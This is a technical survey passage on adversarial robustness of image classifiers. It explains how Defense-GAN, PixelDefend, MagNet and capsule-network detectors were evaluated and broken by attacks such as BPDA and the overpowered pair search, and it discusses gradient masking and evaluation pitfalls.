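The white-box attacker knew the classifier, the generator and the search procedure. In the harshest version the attacker also knew the random starting codes, which made little difference to the results. Samangouei and colleagues used three attacks:

- The fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.3.
- A randomised version, RAND+FGSM, which first moves every pixel by 0.05 in a random direction and then spends the remaining 0.25 on a gradient step. It is meant for adversarially trained networks, whose gradient at the original image can mislead a one-step attack.
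- The Carlini-Wagner attack in L2, with 100 steps and the constant c fixed at 100. Carlini and Wagner's own version searches for the best c.

They also tried Defense-GAN on colour photographs, with classifiers that label CelebA faces as male or female. They cropped the photographs and shrank them to 64 by 64 pixels, added a layer to the generator, and cut the number of starts from 10 to 2. Each range covers the four classifiers. The classifiers used with Defense-GAN were trained on reconstructions.

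| Dataset and attack | No defence | Defense-GAN | MagNet | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fast gradient sign | 2–33% | 96–99% | 8–19% | 6–79% |
| MNIST, RAND+FGSM | 2–18% | 94–99% | 9–17% | 14–91% |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 3–14% | 92–99% | 2–4% | 1–28% |
| CelebA, fast gradient sign | 5–10% | 91–93% | 9–11% | 11–78% |
| CelebA, RAND+FGSM | 5–18% | 90–93% | 10–11% | 7–70% |
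| CelebA, Carlini-Wagner | 4–7% | 75–82% | 10% | 7–57% |

On Fashion-MNIST, Defense-GAN kept accuracy between 63% and 90% under the two gradient sign attacks. The lower figures are for classifier B, which reached only 75% on clean images.

These margins are large. Defense-GAN lost almost no accuracy on MNIST, but it lost more on the faces. The four classifiers were right on about 95% to 97% of the faces without any attack or defence, and the Carlini-Wagner attack lowered that by 14 to 20 percentage points.

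This comparison uses a weak version of adversarial training. Samangouei and colleagues generated the training examples with only the single-step fast gradient sign method, and they attribute the defence's collapse under the Carlini-Wagner attack to poor generalisation from one attack to another. Mądry and colleagues had already replaced the single step with projected gradient descent. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, later examined that version on CIFAR-10 and could not reduce its claimed robustness. They note that networks trained only against L-infinity changes gain limited protection under other distances, so a stronger baseline might still have performed poorly against an L2 attack. But the experiments do not show whether Defense-GAN was better than the best adversarial training of its time.

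### Differentiating through the search

Samangouei and colleagues had an explanation for the white-box results. An attacker who wants to know how a pixel of x affects the label has to follow the effect back through the classifier, the generator and the search. The first two are ordinary networks and present no difficulty. The search is a loop in which x enters at every step:

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta \, \nabla_z \lVert G(z_t) - x \rVert_2^2$$

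where η is the step size. Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives

$$\frac{\partial z_{t+1}}{\partial x} = (I - \eta H_t)\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x} + 2\eta\, J(z_t)^\top$$

Here J(z_t) is the matrix of derivatives of the generated pixels with respect to the code, and H_t is the matrix of second derivatives of the squared error with respect to the code. The attacker has to apply this rule L times, which is called unrolling the loop. With L = 200, the effect of x on the first step is multiplied by 199 factors of the form I − ηH_t.

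Those factors can make the result useless as well as computationally demanding. Where the error surface curves downwards in some direction, the factor in that direction is larger than 1. If it stays at 1.1, the first step's contribution is multiplied by about 170 million. If it stays at 0.9 instead, that contribution falls below a billionth of its original size and only the later steps matter. Ilyas, Jalal and colleagues made the same argument for their nearly identical method, Invert and Classify, saying that a search with thousands of gradient steps is hard to unroll into something an attacker can differentiate.

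Samangouei and colleagues report that, under the white-box fast gradient sign method, classifier A kept 98.8% accuracy with 200 search steps (L = 200) but 94.7% with 25. They conclude that a longer search makes the defence more robust to such attacks. However, a short search also reconstructs clean images badly. In their tests of another classifier on MNIST, cutting the search from 200 steps to 25 lowered clean accuracy by about six points. That is more than the 4.1 points they attribute to the attack, so poor reconstruction alone could explain the lower accuracy under attack.

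The argument also applies to only one way of computing a gradient. Even if unrolling fails, adversarial examples may still exist, and another attack may find them. Two features of the original results suggest that such examples did exist, and Athalye and colleagues list both features among the usual signs of gradient masking.

The black-box attacks reduced accuracy more than the white-box ones. For classifier A on Fashion-MNIST, the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.3 left 88% accuracy when the attacker had full knowledge of the system and 48% to 59% when the attacker had to use a substitute model. A white-box attacker can always ignore the extra knowledge and run the black-box attack, so the true white-box accuracy is no higher than 48%. On MNIST, the corresponding accuracies were 99% for the white-box attack and 91% to 93% for the black-box attack.

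The Carlini-Wagner attack failed on more than nine in ten MNIST images, even though it has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image. Without a limit, an attacker could turn a 3 into an 8, so a properly working attack should succeed on every image.

Accounts of the white-box attacks also differ. Athalye and colleagues describe them as attacks on the unrolled loop, and think they rarely succeeded because unrolling broke the gradients. Lin and colleagues, who include two of Defense-GAN's three inventors, wrote in 2019 that earlier work on such defences had either not considered end-to-end attacks or not succeeded with them. On either account, the 92% to 99% shows how little those attacks achieved and is not good evidence of robustness to a better one. Later attacks tested whether an attacker could get round the loop.

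### Limits the inventors named

Samangouei and colleagues concluded by warning that the defence depends on the quality of the GAN, and that GANs are hard to train. A poorly trained GAN reduces accuracy on both clean and attacked images, as the 44% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 later confirmed.

The other warning is that L and R are critical and may be hard to choose without knowing the attack. This weakens one of the method's main selling points, that it assumes nothing about the attacker. Training the generator requires no such assumptions, but the best L, the number of search steps, depends on the size of the perturbation. Increasing L makes the loop harder for an attacker to unroll, but the reconstruction then copies more of the perturbation.

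The Defense-GAN paper describes the search's running time as acceptable for most applications. A year later, Lin and colleagues wrote that the search was extremely slow, needed careful tuning for every dataset and generator, and was poorly suited to deeper generators.

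## How attackers got past Defense-GAN

The original white-box attacks on Defense-GAN achieved little, probably because they relied on differentiating through its search. Athalye and colleagues found two attacks that avoid this, one of which defeats only an idealised version of the defence. Jalal and colleagues later adapted that attack to the real defence and reduced its accuracy on MNIST to 3–5%.

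### Gradient masking

Gradient masking hides adversarial examples from an attacker without removing them. For example, suppose a classifier rounds one pixel's brightness to 0 or 1 and labels the pixel dark or bright. At a brightness of 0.45, a tiny change doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and an attack that follows the gradient leaves the pixel unchanged, even though raising the brightness by 0.06 would change the label.

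Athalye and colleagues distinguish three causes of masked gradients. Some defences include a step, such as rounding, that has no useful derivative. Some make random choices, so a gradient computed on one run is unreliable on the next. Others, such as Defense-GAN with its search, run a long chain of computations whose derivative explodes or vanishes. Of nine defences at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee, seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of them completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially.

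One warning sign is a black-box attack that does more damage than a white-box one, as happened in Defense-GAN's original tests. In the Defense-GAN paper, Samangouei and colleagues say that adversarial training also tends to resist white-box attacks better than black-box ones, and they blame gradient masking.

Athalye and colleagues list other signs. A single-step attack may beat one with many steps, or random sampling may find adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks missed. Allowing much larger changes to the image may also do little to improve an attack.

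### Searching the generator's range

The first attack considers only images that the generator can produce. A perfect projector would leave such an image alone, because the generated image nearest to G(z) is G(z) itself. The attacker therefore needs only a code whose image is close to x and fools the classifier. Athalye and colleagues look for one by minimising

$$\lVert G(z) - x \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

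where ℓ is a loss that falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label, and c sets how much that counts against closeness. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so it neither explodes nor vanishes.

They trained a Wasserstein GAN on MNIST and a classifier with 99.3% accuracy. For each test image, they started from the code that inversion had found and ran 50,000 gradient steps, which took less than a minute. The attack succeeded on every image. The average change was 0.0027, measured as L2 distance divided by the number of pixels (784), compared with 0.0019 for the same classifier without a defence. In ordinary L2 units, these are about 2.1 and 1.45. Even a perfect projection would therefore have required changes only about 46% larger.

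Adversarial examples exist inside the generator's range, where projection cannot remove them. Some may be digits that nobody would write, because a GAN's range also includes images between the classes. The defence would still fail on these, even though the flaw would be in the generator.

### Why the real projection escaped

This attack does not work on Defense-GAN as built. The defence searches from random codes and stops after a fixed number of steps, so when it receives G(z) it usually returns a slightly different image. That difference is often enough to undo the attack, because an attack that minimises the change produces an image that barely crosses the classifier's decision boundary.

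Suppose generated images lie along a line, with the original at 0, and the classifier's label switches at 2. The attacker stops at 2.01. If the search misses its target by up to 0.5 in either direction, about half of its results fall below 2, where the classifier labels them correctly.

Jalal and colleagues saw the same effect in their own defence, Invert and Classify, which projects images in nearly the same way. They suggested that misclassified images are so rare within the range that a small random displacement misses them. They wrote that they would not want to rely on this noise for the defence's security.

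The gap between ideal and actual projection makes these defences hard to test. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (2020) attributed the difficulty to images that do not lie completely within the generator's range. The paper avoids this problem by using a version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, that contains only images a GAN can produce. The meta-reviewer welcomed this set-up but did not believe the proposed defence worked.

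### BPDA

The second attack targets the defence as built. BPDA runs the real projection forwards, but when it computes the gradient it pretends that the projection returned its input unchanged. If g is the projection and ℓ is the classifier's loss, the approximation is

$$\nabla_x\, \ell(g(x)) \;\approx\; \nabla_u\, \ell(u)\,\Big|_{u = g(x)}$$

One step of the attack on Defense-GAN goes as follows:

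1. Run the full search on the current image x to get its reconstruction G(z\*).
2. Give G(z\*) to the classifier and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of G(z\*).
3. Apply that gradient to x, while also penalising the L2 distance from the original image.

In the rounding example, the pixel at 0.45 rounds to 0. BPDA takes the classifier's gradient at 0, which points towards "bright", and raises the pixel until it rounds to 1. The attacker has to keep the real projection in the forward pass. Without it, BPDA would be an attack on the undefended classifier, which Athalye and colleagues found could be completely ineffective.

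A simple case shows why such a crude gradient can work. Suppose the generator's range is a flat sheet near the reconstruction and the projection is exact. The true gradient is then P∇ℓ, where P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the sheet. BPDA moves x along ∇ℓ instead. For a small step size t, this changes the loss by about t‖P∇ℓ‖², which is never negative, so the step does not help the defender. But the projection discards the part of the step that points off the sheet, and that part still counts towards the size of the perturbation. A real generator's range is curved and the search is inexact, so the approximation is worse in practice.

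BPDA reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 55%, far below the 92% to 99% in the original white-box tests. Successful attacks changed images by no more than 0.0051, or about 4.0 in L2, but BPDA still failed on more than half of the images. In the slides for their conference talk, Athalye and colleagues listed Defense-GAN on MNIST as a challenge for other attackers because they had broken it "only partially".

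The attack is also slow because each attack step repeats the defender's search. Jalal and colleagues report that Athalye and colleagues ran that search for 20,000 steps from each of 20 starting points. At those settings, one BPDA step requires 400,000 updates to latent codes.

Later BPDA tests gave different results. *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion* reports that BPDA can reduce Defense-GAN's accuracy by 45% on MNIST and 59% on Fashion-MNIST. In the BPDA test by Lin and colleagues, accuracy fell much less on both datasets. The outcome seems to depend heavily on the settings of the attack and the defence.

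### PixelDefend, a similar defence

BPDA did much more damage to PixelDefend, which also redraws the image before an ordinary classifier sees it. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, used a PixelCNN, a generative model that predicts each value in an image from the values before it. Multiplying these predictions gives the probability of the whole image:

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

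The defence looks for a more probable image close to the input. It goes through the image one value at a time and replaces each with the most probable value within 16 levels of the original, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

PixelDefend was tested on CIFAR-10 against attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 levels (ε = 0.031). The strongest attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 92% to 0%, while the same network with PixelDefend kept 46% accuracy. These attacks targeted the classifier and ignored the purification step.

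Song and colleagues had three reasons to think that an attack on the whole system would be difficult:

- They unrolled the purification and attacked it end to end, but the gradients vanished and the "adversarial" images came out identical to the originals. This took about 10 hours for 100 images.
- Gradient-based optimisation also did badly at finding more probable images, often making them less probable instead.
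- They had trained the PixelCNN and the classifier separately, so they expected few changes to fool both.

They released their code and invited attacks.

Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce accuracy to 9% at the same ε. Adding PixelDefend to a classifier already trained with Mądry and colleagues' method did not make it more robust. The first two reasons concerned how well gradient methods worked, and BPDA avoided differentiating the purification. Athalye and colleagues also reject running time as a defence, because a classifier is not more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

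The identity function probably approximates PixelDefend better than it does Defense-GAN. PixelDefend can change each pixel value by only 16 levels, about 6% of the scale, so its output stays close to its input, while Defense-GAN has no such limit. The datasets also differ, and MNIST is easier to defend, so we can't isolate the cause from these two results.

### Searching over pairs of latent codes

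Jalal and colleagues used the generator's range again, this time to bound every possible attack. Invert and Classify rejects any input farther than η from its reconstruction. An attacker therefore needs two inputs, x and x′, that are at most ε apart, are each within η of their reconstructions, and receive different labels. By the triangle inequality, the reconstructions G(z) and G(z′) are then at most 2η + ε apart.

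Every successful attack thus corresponds to a pair of latent codes whose images are close together but get different labels. Jalal and colleagues search for such pairs directly:

$$\max_{z,\,z'} \; \lVert C(G(z)) - C(G(z')) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert G(z) - G(z') \rVert_2 \le 2\eta + \varepsilon$$

where C returns the classifier's probabilities for each class. The true maximum is an upper limit on how far any attack could move the classifier's output. It also covers mistakes in the defender's search: if that search receives G(z) and returns a nearby G(z′) instead, the pair is among those considered.

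This is called the overpowered attack because it gives the attacker more freedom than a real attacker has. Neither image in the pair has to come from the test set, and the attacker in effect chooses what the defender's search returns. Finding such a pair therefore doesn't guarantee that the real defence can be fooled.

To enforce the distance limit, they add a multiplier λ:

$$\max_{z,\,z'} \min_{\lambda \le 0} \; \lVert C(G(z)) - C(G(z')) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \big( \lVert G(z) - G(z') \rVert_2^2 - (2\eta + \varepsilon)^2 \big)$$

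If the images are too far apart, the bracket is positive, and the minimiser can make the total arbitrarily low by choosing a very negative λ. If the images are close enough, its best choice is λ = 0, and only the first term remains. In practice, the attack alternates between gradient steps that change the codes to raise the total and steps that change λ to lower it, and none of these steps differentiates through the defender's search.

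The attack was tested on a classifier that labels CelebA faces as male or female. After 10,000 iterations, 93% of the image pairs were close enough together, and in 57% of those pairs the classifier gave the two images different labels. None of these images fooled the full defence, because its search was inexact.

Many of the faces were also ambiguous to people. The attack often altered features related to gender, such as facial hair, so the classifier was not always wrong to change its label. Jalal and colleagues objected more to the classifier's confidence, which stayed close to 0 or 1 even on borderline faces.

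### Averaging over the errors of the search

To attack a particular test image x, Jalal and colleagues search for a single code and require its image to stay close to x. So far this resembles the range search of Athalye and colleagues. They then add random noise to the generated image and maximise the average result:

$$\max_z \; \mathbb{E}_\tau \Big[ \mathcal{L}\Big( C\Big( G(z) + \sigma \frac{\tau}{\lVert \tau \rVert_2} \Big),\, y \Big) \Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\lVert G(z) - x \rVert_2}{784} \le 0.0051$$

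Here C returns the classifier's raw scores, and 𝓛 is the highest wrong-class score minus the score of the correct class y, so it is positive when the classifier is wrong. The vector τ is Gaussian noise rescaled to length σ. Each step averages over 100 noise vectors.

The noise simulates the errors of the defender's search. When Defense-GAN receives G(z), it may return a neighbouring image, so the attacker wants the neighbours misclassified too. In the example of images along a line, the attacker now moves from 2.01 to 2.6, so that an error of 0.5 in either direction still gives a value above 2. The limit of 0.0051 allows this, since the earlier range search needed only 0.0027 on average.

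They tested the attack at two settings of the defence. The table compares it with the earlier attacks on MNIST. Sizes are again given as L2 distance divided by 784.

| Attack | Defender's search | Size of change | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, original tests | 200 steps, 10 starts | No fixed limit | 92–99% |
| Range search | Perfect projection assumed | 0.0027 on average | 0% |
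| BPDA | 20,000 steps, 20 starts | Up to 0.0051 | 55% |
| Range search with noise | 20,000 steps, 20 starts | Up to 0.0051 | 3% |
| Range search with noise | 200 steps, 10 starts | Up to 0.0051 | 5% |

For the longer search, they used noise of length σ = 0.5. The shorter search gives more varied reconstructions of the same image, so they tried six values of σ between 1 and 3.5 for each image. Trying several images against a random defence also gives the attacker several chances to succeed by luck, which might account for part of the drop to 5%. This concern does not apply to the 3% result, which used only one value of σ. For some other randomised defences, Athalye and colleagues used a stricter test, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs.

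These attacks could change an image by up to 4.0 in L2 distance, nearly three times the average change that fooled the undefended classifier, so the results do not rule out some protection against smaller changes. But they weaken the original finding that the Carlini-Wagner attack failed on most images, because that attack had no fixed size limit.

### Adversarial training on the pairs

Jalal and colleagues also used the pairs to train more robust classifiers, which they call the Robust Manifold Defense. For faces, they trained the classifier to give similar outputs to both images in a pair. When they ran the overpowered attack again, the retrained classifier gave the two images different labels in 22% of the new pairs, down from 57%. The average KL divergence between the two predictions fell from 2.47 to 0.08, so most of the remaining disagreements were between uncertain predictions.

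On MNIST, they started with a classifier that they had trained by Mądry and colleagues' method against changes of up to 1.5 in L2. They then repeated the following cycle about ten times:

1. Use the overpowered attack to find 50 pairs of generated digits that are close together but get different labels.
2. Take one small gradient step that makes the classifier's outputs for each pair more alike.
3. Resume ordinary adversarial training for five epochs, or passes through the training images.

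The generated digits came from a VAE's decoder. The procedure uses the decoder only during training, and the finished classifier takes the input image without projecting it first. Unlike Defense-GAN, it therefore has no search loop that could hide its gradients.

They compared it with Mądry and colleagues' method alone and with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its perturbed copy. All three methods trained classifiers against changes of up to 1.5. The figures are accuracies on MNIST test images attacked with projected gradient descent.

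| L2 limit | Attack steps | Mądry and colleagues | TRADES | Jalal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 40 | 89.93% | 91.88% | 96.26% |
| 1.5 | 100 | 89.87% | 91.82% | 96.25% |
| 2.5 | 40 | 76.09% | 69.59% | 95.21% |
| 2.5 | 100 | 75.90% | 68.86% | 95.16% |

Jalal and colleagues suggest that the pairs helped because they did not come from the training set. Ordinary adversarial training had reached 100% robust accuracy on the training images but stalled at about 90% on the test images. The new pairs may have moved the classifier away from that solution and let further training find a better one. Too many pairs did harm, because the classifier could overfit to quirks of the generator and guess at random on real digits.

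Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues argue in *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* that adversarial examples off the surface of natural images improve robustness, while those on it improve generalisation. This fits the account here, since Jalal and colleagues combined both kinds and their starting classifier had a generalisation problem. Researchers are still pursuing related combinations. *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection* (2025), for example, places an autoencoder's projection inside adversarial training.

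### Is the 96% figure reliable?

The only attack in that comparison was projected gradient descent, with at most 100 steps. When the L2 limit rose from 1.5 to 2.5, accuracy under the 40-step attack fell by 14 points for Mądry and colleagues' method and 22 points for TRADES, but by only one point for the new classifier. Athalye and colleagues list such a small gain from a much larger limit as a sign of gradient masking. The classifier might be that robust, but the attack might also be getting stuck.

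Other work on MNIST makes the second explanation plausible. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) compared several attacks on MNIST models under L2 limits. Even the stronger of two versions of projected gradient descent overestimated robust accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average, and by 50 in the worst case, compared with the lowest accuracy found by any attack.

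Adversarial training can itself cause gradient masking. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) found it in an MNIST model trained against L-infinity changes. Under gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks, this model had a lower training loss than models trained for those attacks, yet it was not robust to them. *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* (2018) found that Mądry and colleagues' MNIST model was less robust when the attacker took 10,000 steps instead of 1,000. The model's gradients were close to zero in parts of image space, so the attack needed more steps to make progress. Jalal and colleagues trained against L2 changes, which may avoid some of these problems, but 100 steps are too few to show that it does.

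Many strong claims from this period failed under better attacks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) tested a large collection of defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of varied attacks. Several defences that had been reported as the most robust to date were significantly less robust than Mądry and colleagues' method. The most robust MNIST model in these tests had a mathematical guarantee of at least 93.32% robust accuracy, but the 96.26% figure has no such guarantee.

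No published work appears to have re-evaluated Jalal and colleagues' MNIST classifier. The closest is an undated student project by Prakash, Fernandes and Lau at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They tried several attacks on the Robust Manifold Defense, including single-pixel changes and one based on the geometry of a VAE. They did not break it completely, but one small team's failure to do so is weak evidence of robustness.

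## Rejecting inputs that reconstruct badly

A projection defence finds the reconstruction error of every input but makes no use of it. If adversarial images really do lie farther from the generator's range than clean ones, the defender can treat a large error as an alarm and refuse to classify the image. Samangouei and colleagues proposed this as an addition to Defense-GAN. Their test flags an input x as an attack when

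$$\lVert G(z^*) - x\rVert_2^2 > \theta$$

where z\* is the best code the search found and θ is a threshold that the defender chooses.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose ten clean images have squared errors of 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 9, and ten attacked images have errors of 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 14. The two groups overlap, so every threshold makes some mistakes:

| Threshold θ | Clean images flagged | Attacked images missed |
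|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 6.5 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 9.5 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of attacks caught against the share of clean images flagged, for every possible θ. The area under the curve is the probability that a random attacked image has a larger error than a random clean one, with ties counting as half. The area is 1 for a perfect detector, 0.5 for guessing, and 0.875 in this example.

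The best threshold also depends on how common attacks are. If one input in 1,000 is an attack and θ is 6.5, then 10,000 inputs include 10 attacks, and the detector catches 7 of them. It also flags 999 clean images, so more than 99% of its alarms are false.

A defender who doesn't know what the attacks will look like can set θ using only clean images. For example, flagging every input whose reconstruction error is above the 95th percentile for clean images fixes the false-alarm rate at about 5%, though the miss rate then depends on the attacker.

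### Defense-GAN's detection test

Samangouei and colleagues compared the reconstruction errors of clean MNIST and Fashion-MNIST test images with those of attacked versions. Detection worked well when the search used many steps and many starts. The number of starts mattered a great deal because a search with a single start often fails on clean images too and gives them large errors.

Small perturbations were hard to detect at low false-alarm rates. If the search finds the closest image the generator can produce, a perturbation raises the distance to the generator's range by at most its own L2 length. A change of 0.01 at every pixel of an MNIST image has a length of 0.28, and an increase that small is hard to distinguish from the normal variation in distance between clean images.

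These tests used the fast gradient sign method, run on a substitute network. This attack is designed only to change the predicted label, not to keep the reconstruction error low, so the curves don't show how the detector would perform against someone trying to evade it.

### MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) had already combined rejection with reconstruction. It uses autoencoders, networks that learn to copy their input to their output, trained only on clean images. A detector rejects images that are far from the clean data. A "reformer" then replaces each remaining image x with the autoencoder's copy, ae(x), and passes the copy to the classifier.

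The basic detector rejects an input x when its reconstruction error ‖x − ae(x)‖ exceeds a threshold. On MNIST, Meng and Chen used two such detectors, one with L2 distance and one with L1 distance (the sum of the absolute pixel differences). They set each threshold to reject at most 0.1% of clean validation images.

For CIFAR-10 they added detectors that compare the classifier's predictions before and after reconstruction. If P is the list of class probabilities for x and Q is the list for ae(x), the measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

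$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The measure is zero when the predictions agree and grows as they separate. A difference can be hard to detect when the predictions are very confident, so Meng and Chen first divide the classifier's raw scores by a "temperature" of 10 or 40. With two classes and raw scores of 20 and 0, the first class has a probability of almost 1. At a temperature of 10 this falls to 0.88, and a small change in the raw scores then has a larger effect on the probability.

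MagNet lowered clean accuracy from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. Against ten attack settings on each dataset, it scored at least 92% on MNIST and 76% on CIFAR-10. These scores count a rejected attack as a success, so MagNet could score higher on some attacked CIFAR-10 images (100%) than on clean ones.

Raising the confidence setting of the Carlini-Wagner attack makes the classifier favor the wrong class by a larger margin, but usually requires a larger change to the image. On CIFAR-10, the reformer undid most low-confidence attacks, and the detectors caught most high-confidence ones. Performance dipped at confidence levels in between but stayed above 80%.

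In all these tests the attacker knew the classifier but not MagNet. When Meng and Chen ran the Carlini-Wagner attack against the reformer itself, every adversarial example fooled it. They thought an attacker with full knowledge would be very difficult to defend against, and suggested keeping part of the defence secret, like the key to a cipher. They trained eight autoencoders on CIFAR-10, with a penalty for resembling one another, and picked one at random for each test. Accuracy was near zero when the attacker had guessed the right autoencoder and above 90% otherwise, averaging about 81%. That is roughly the average expected from a one-in-eight chance of guessing right, and it assumes that the attacker prepares for only one autoencoder at a time.

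### The transfer attack on MagNet

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, prepared for many at once. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, separate from the 16 in the defence, and looked for one image that would get past all of them:

$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert x' - x\rVert_2^2 + c\sum_j \ell\big(R_j(x')\big) + d\sum_j \max\big(D_j(x') - \tau_j,\, 0\big)$$

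Here R_j(x′) is the image after it passes through the attacker's j-th reformer, and ℓ is large until the classifier gives that image the attacker's chosen label. D_j(x′) is the j-th detector's score and τ_j is its threshold, so the last term disappears once no detector flags the image. The constants c and d set the balance between the terms. As a safety margin, Carlini and Wagner made their own detectors stricter than the real ones, flagging 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%.

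They then submitted the resulting images to the real defence, whose weights they had not used:

| Dataset | Success against MagNet | Mean L2 change, no defence | Mean L2 change, MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

MagNet forced the attacker to make changes 37% larger on MNIST and 50% larger on CIFAR-10, but otherwise offered almost no protection. Keeping the autoencoders secret did not help because an image that fools 32 of them usually fools another trained on similar data.

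MagNet had done well against L2 attacks when the attacker was unaware of it, but *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that it was less effective under the same conditions against attacks that keep the L1 distance small.

### Adversarial examples with no reconstruction error

The detector's main weakness is that an attacker can look for an image G(z) inside the generator's range that the classifier mislabels. Such an image has zero distance to the range, so no threshold can reject it without also rejecting every clean image that the generator cannot reproduce exactly. A better search or autoencoder would not fix this. Athalye and colleagues found such images close to every MNIST digit they attacked. Defense-GAN's search is inexact, so G(z) would still have some reconstruction error, but clean images do too.

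The threshold tests only whether an input looks like clean data from any class. InvGAN's feature distance changes how the detector measures resemblance, but it still uses one generator for all classes. A defender can instead test whether the image looks like the class that the classifier chose.

### Reconstructing from the predicted class

Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, built a detector of this kind from a capsule network, which outputs a vector, called a capsule, for each class. The vector's length indicates whether the class is present, and its direction describes attributes of the object, such as its pose. During training, a second network learns to reconstruct the input from only the correct class's capsule. At test time it uses the predicted class's capsule, and the detector flags the image if the L2 reconstruction error is above the 95th percentile for clean images.

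If an attack makes the network label a 4 as a 3, the second network has to redraw the 4 from the capsule for 3s, and the result should match the image poorly. This can work even if the attacked image lies on the surface of natural images. Unlike ABS, which compares all the classes before choosing a label, this detector checks only the label the network has already chosen.

Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) tested the method more thoroughly in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*. They report the undetected rate, the share of attacked images that both fool the classifier and escape the detector. They also designed an attack on the detector. Each step first moves the image towards a wrong label, then moves it to reduce the reconstruction error for the label now predicted. They tuned the balance between the two moves to get the highest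 undetected rate.

The table compares this attack with ordinary projected gradient descent, for untargeted attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers. The last column gives results for a conventional convolutional network with a similar detector.

| Dataset | Largest change per pixel | Capsules, ordinary attack | Capsules, attack on detector | Convolutional, attack on detector |
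|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 0% | 37.9% | 87.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 51% | 75.5% | 86.0% |
| SVHN | 0.1 | 68% | 97.5% | 99.5% |

On MNIST, the detector caught every successful ordinary attack, but it missed more than a third of all attacked images when the attacker took it into account. On SVHN, it was nearly useless. Qin and colleagues suggest that L2 distance measures visual similarity less well in colour images. They also doubt that the method suits photographs with backgrounds, because the capsule for one object would have to encode the whole scene.

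Having to avoid the detector made the attacker's job harder. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong label on MNIST, ordinary projected gradient descent fooled the capsule network on 86% of images. The attack that also tried to evade the detector fooled the network on 51%, with 34% undetected.

Some of this resistance came from masked gradients. In a capsule network, lower-level capsules vote for the classes, and an iterative routing procedure weighs the votes. *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks* (2021) attacked the votes directly, which avoided differentiating through the routing. On CIFAR-10, a capsule network's accuracy was 4.8% under this attack, compared with 17.3% under the usual one. Against the detector on Fashion-MNIST, the vote attack raised the undetected rate from 78.2% to 86.1%.

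### Attacks that change what people see

Frosst and colleagues noticed that many of the images that escaped their detector looked like the class the attacker wanted. For example, a house number altered to be classified as "0" often looked like a 0 to a person. In such cases the network was arguably right to change its label, so the undetected rate overstates how often the defence failed.

Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2020), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks*, tried to produce this effect on purpose. They added two checks to the error threshold, and an attack has to pass all three to go undetected. One flags an image if another class's capsule reconstructs it better than the predicted class's capsule does. The other classifies the reconstruction and flags the image if the label changes.

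On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255 and a 5% false alarm rate, an attack designed for these checks went undetected on 28.9% of images. Two earlier detectors had missed about 98% under attacks designed for them. This comparison makes the new checks look better than they are, because the attack fooled the capsule classifier on only 46.8% of images, and the checks caught a little over a third of those.

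The researchers then asked five people to label each SVHN image. All five chose the attacker's target class for 69.7% of the attacked images that were made with a substitute network and fooled the capsule network undetected, compared with 14.3% for a standard convolutional network. Both attacks could change each pixel by up to 16/255, so the limit alone doesn't explain the difference. The effect was weaker when the attacker had full access to the model, and on CIFAR-10 the attacked images did not reliably resemble the target class.

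### Misleading likelihoods

Another possible defense is to reject images to which a generative model assigns a low likelihood p(x). This fails even without an attacker. Nalisnick and colleagues found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs can give SVHN house numbers higher likelihoods than the photographs. For one family of normalizing flows, which are generative models built from invertible networks, they showed that this would happen regardless of the trained weights. They concluded that likelihood alone cannot identify the training data or images like it.

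Generative models tend to assign high likelihoods to plain images, regardless of training data. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) notes that an image's likelihood closely tracks how well simple software can compress it, and that images of a single colour receive the highest values. It reports similarly counterintuitive results for diffusion models.

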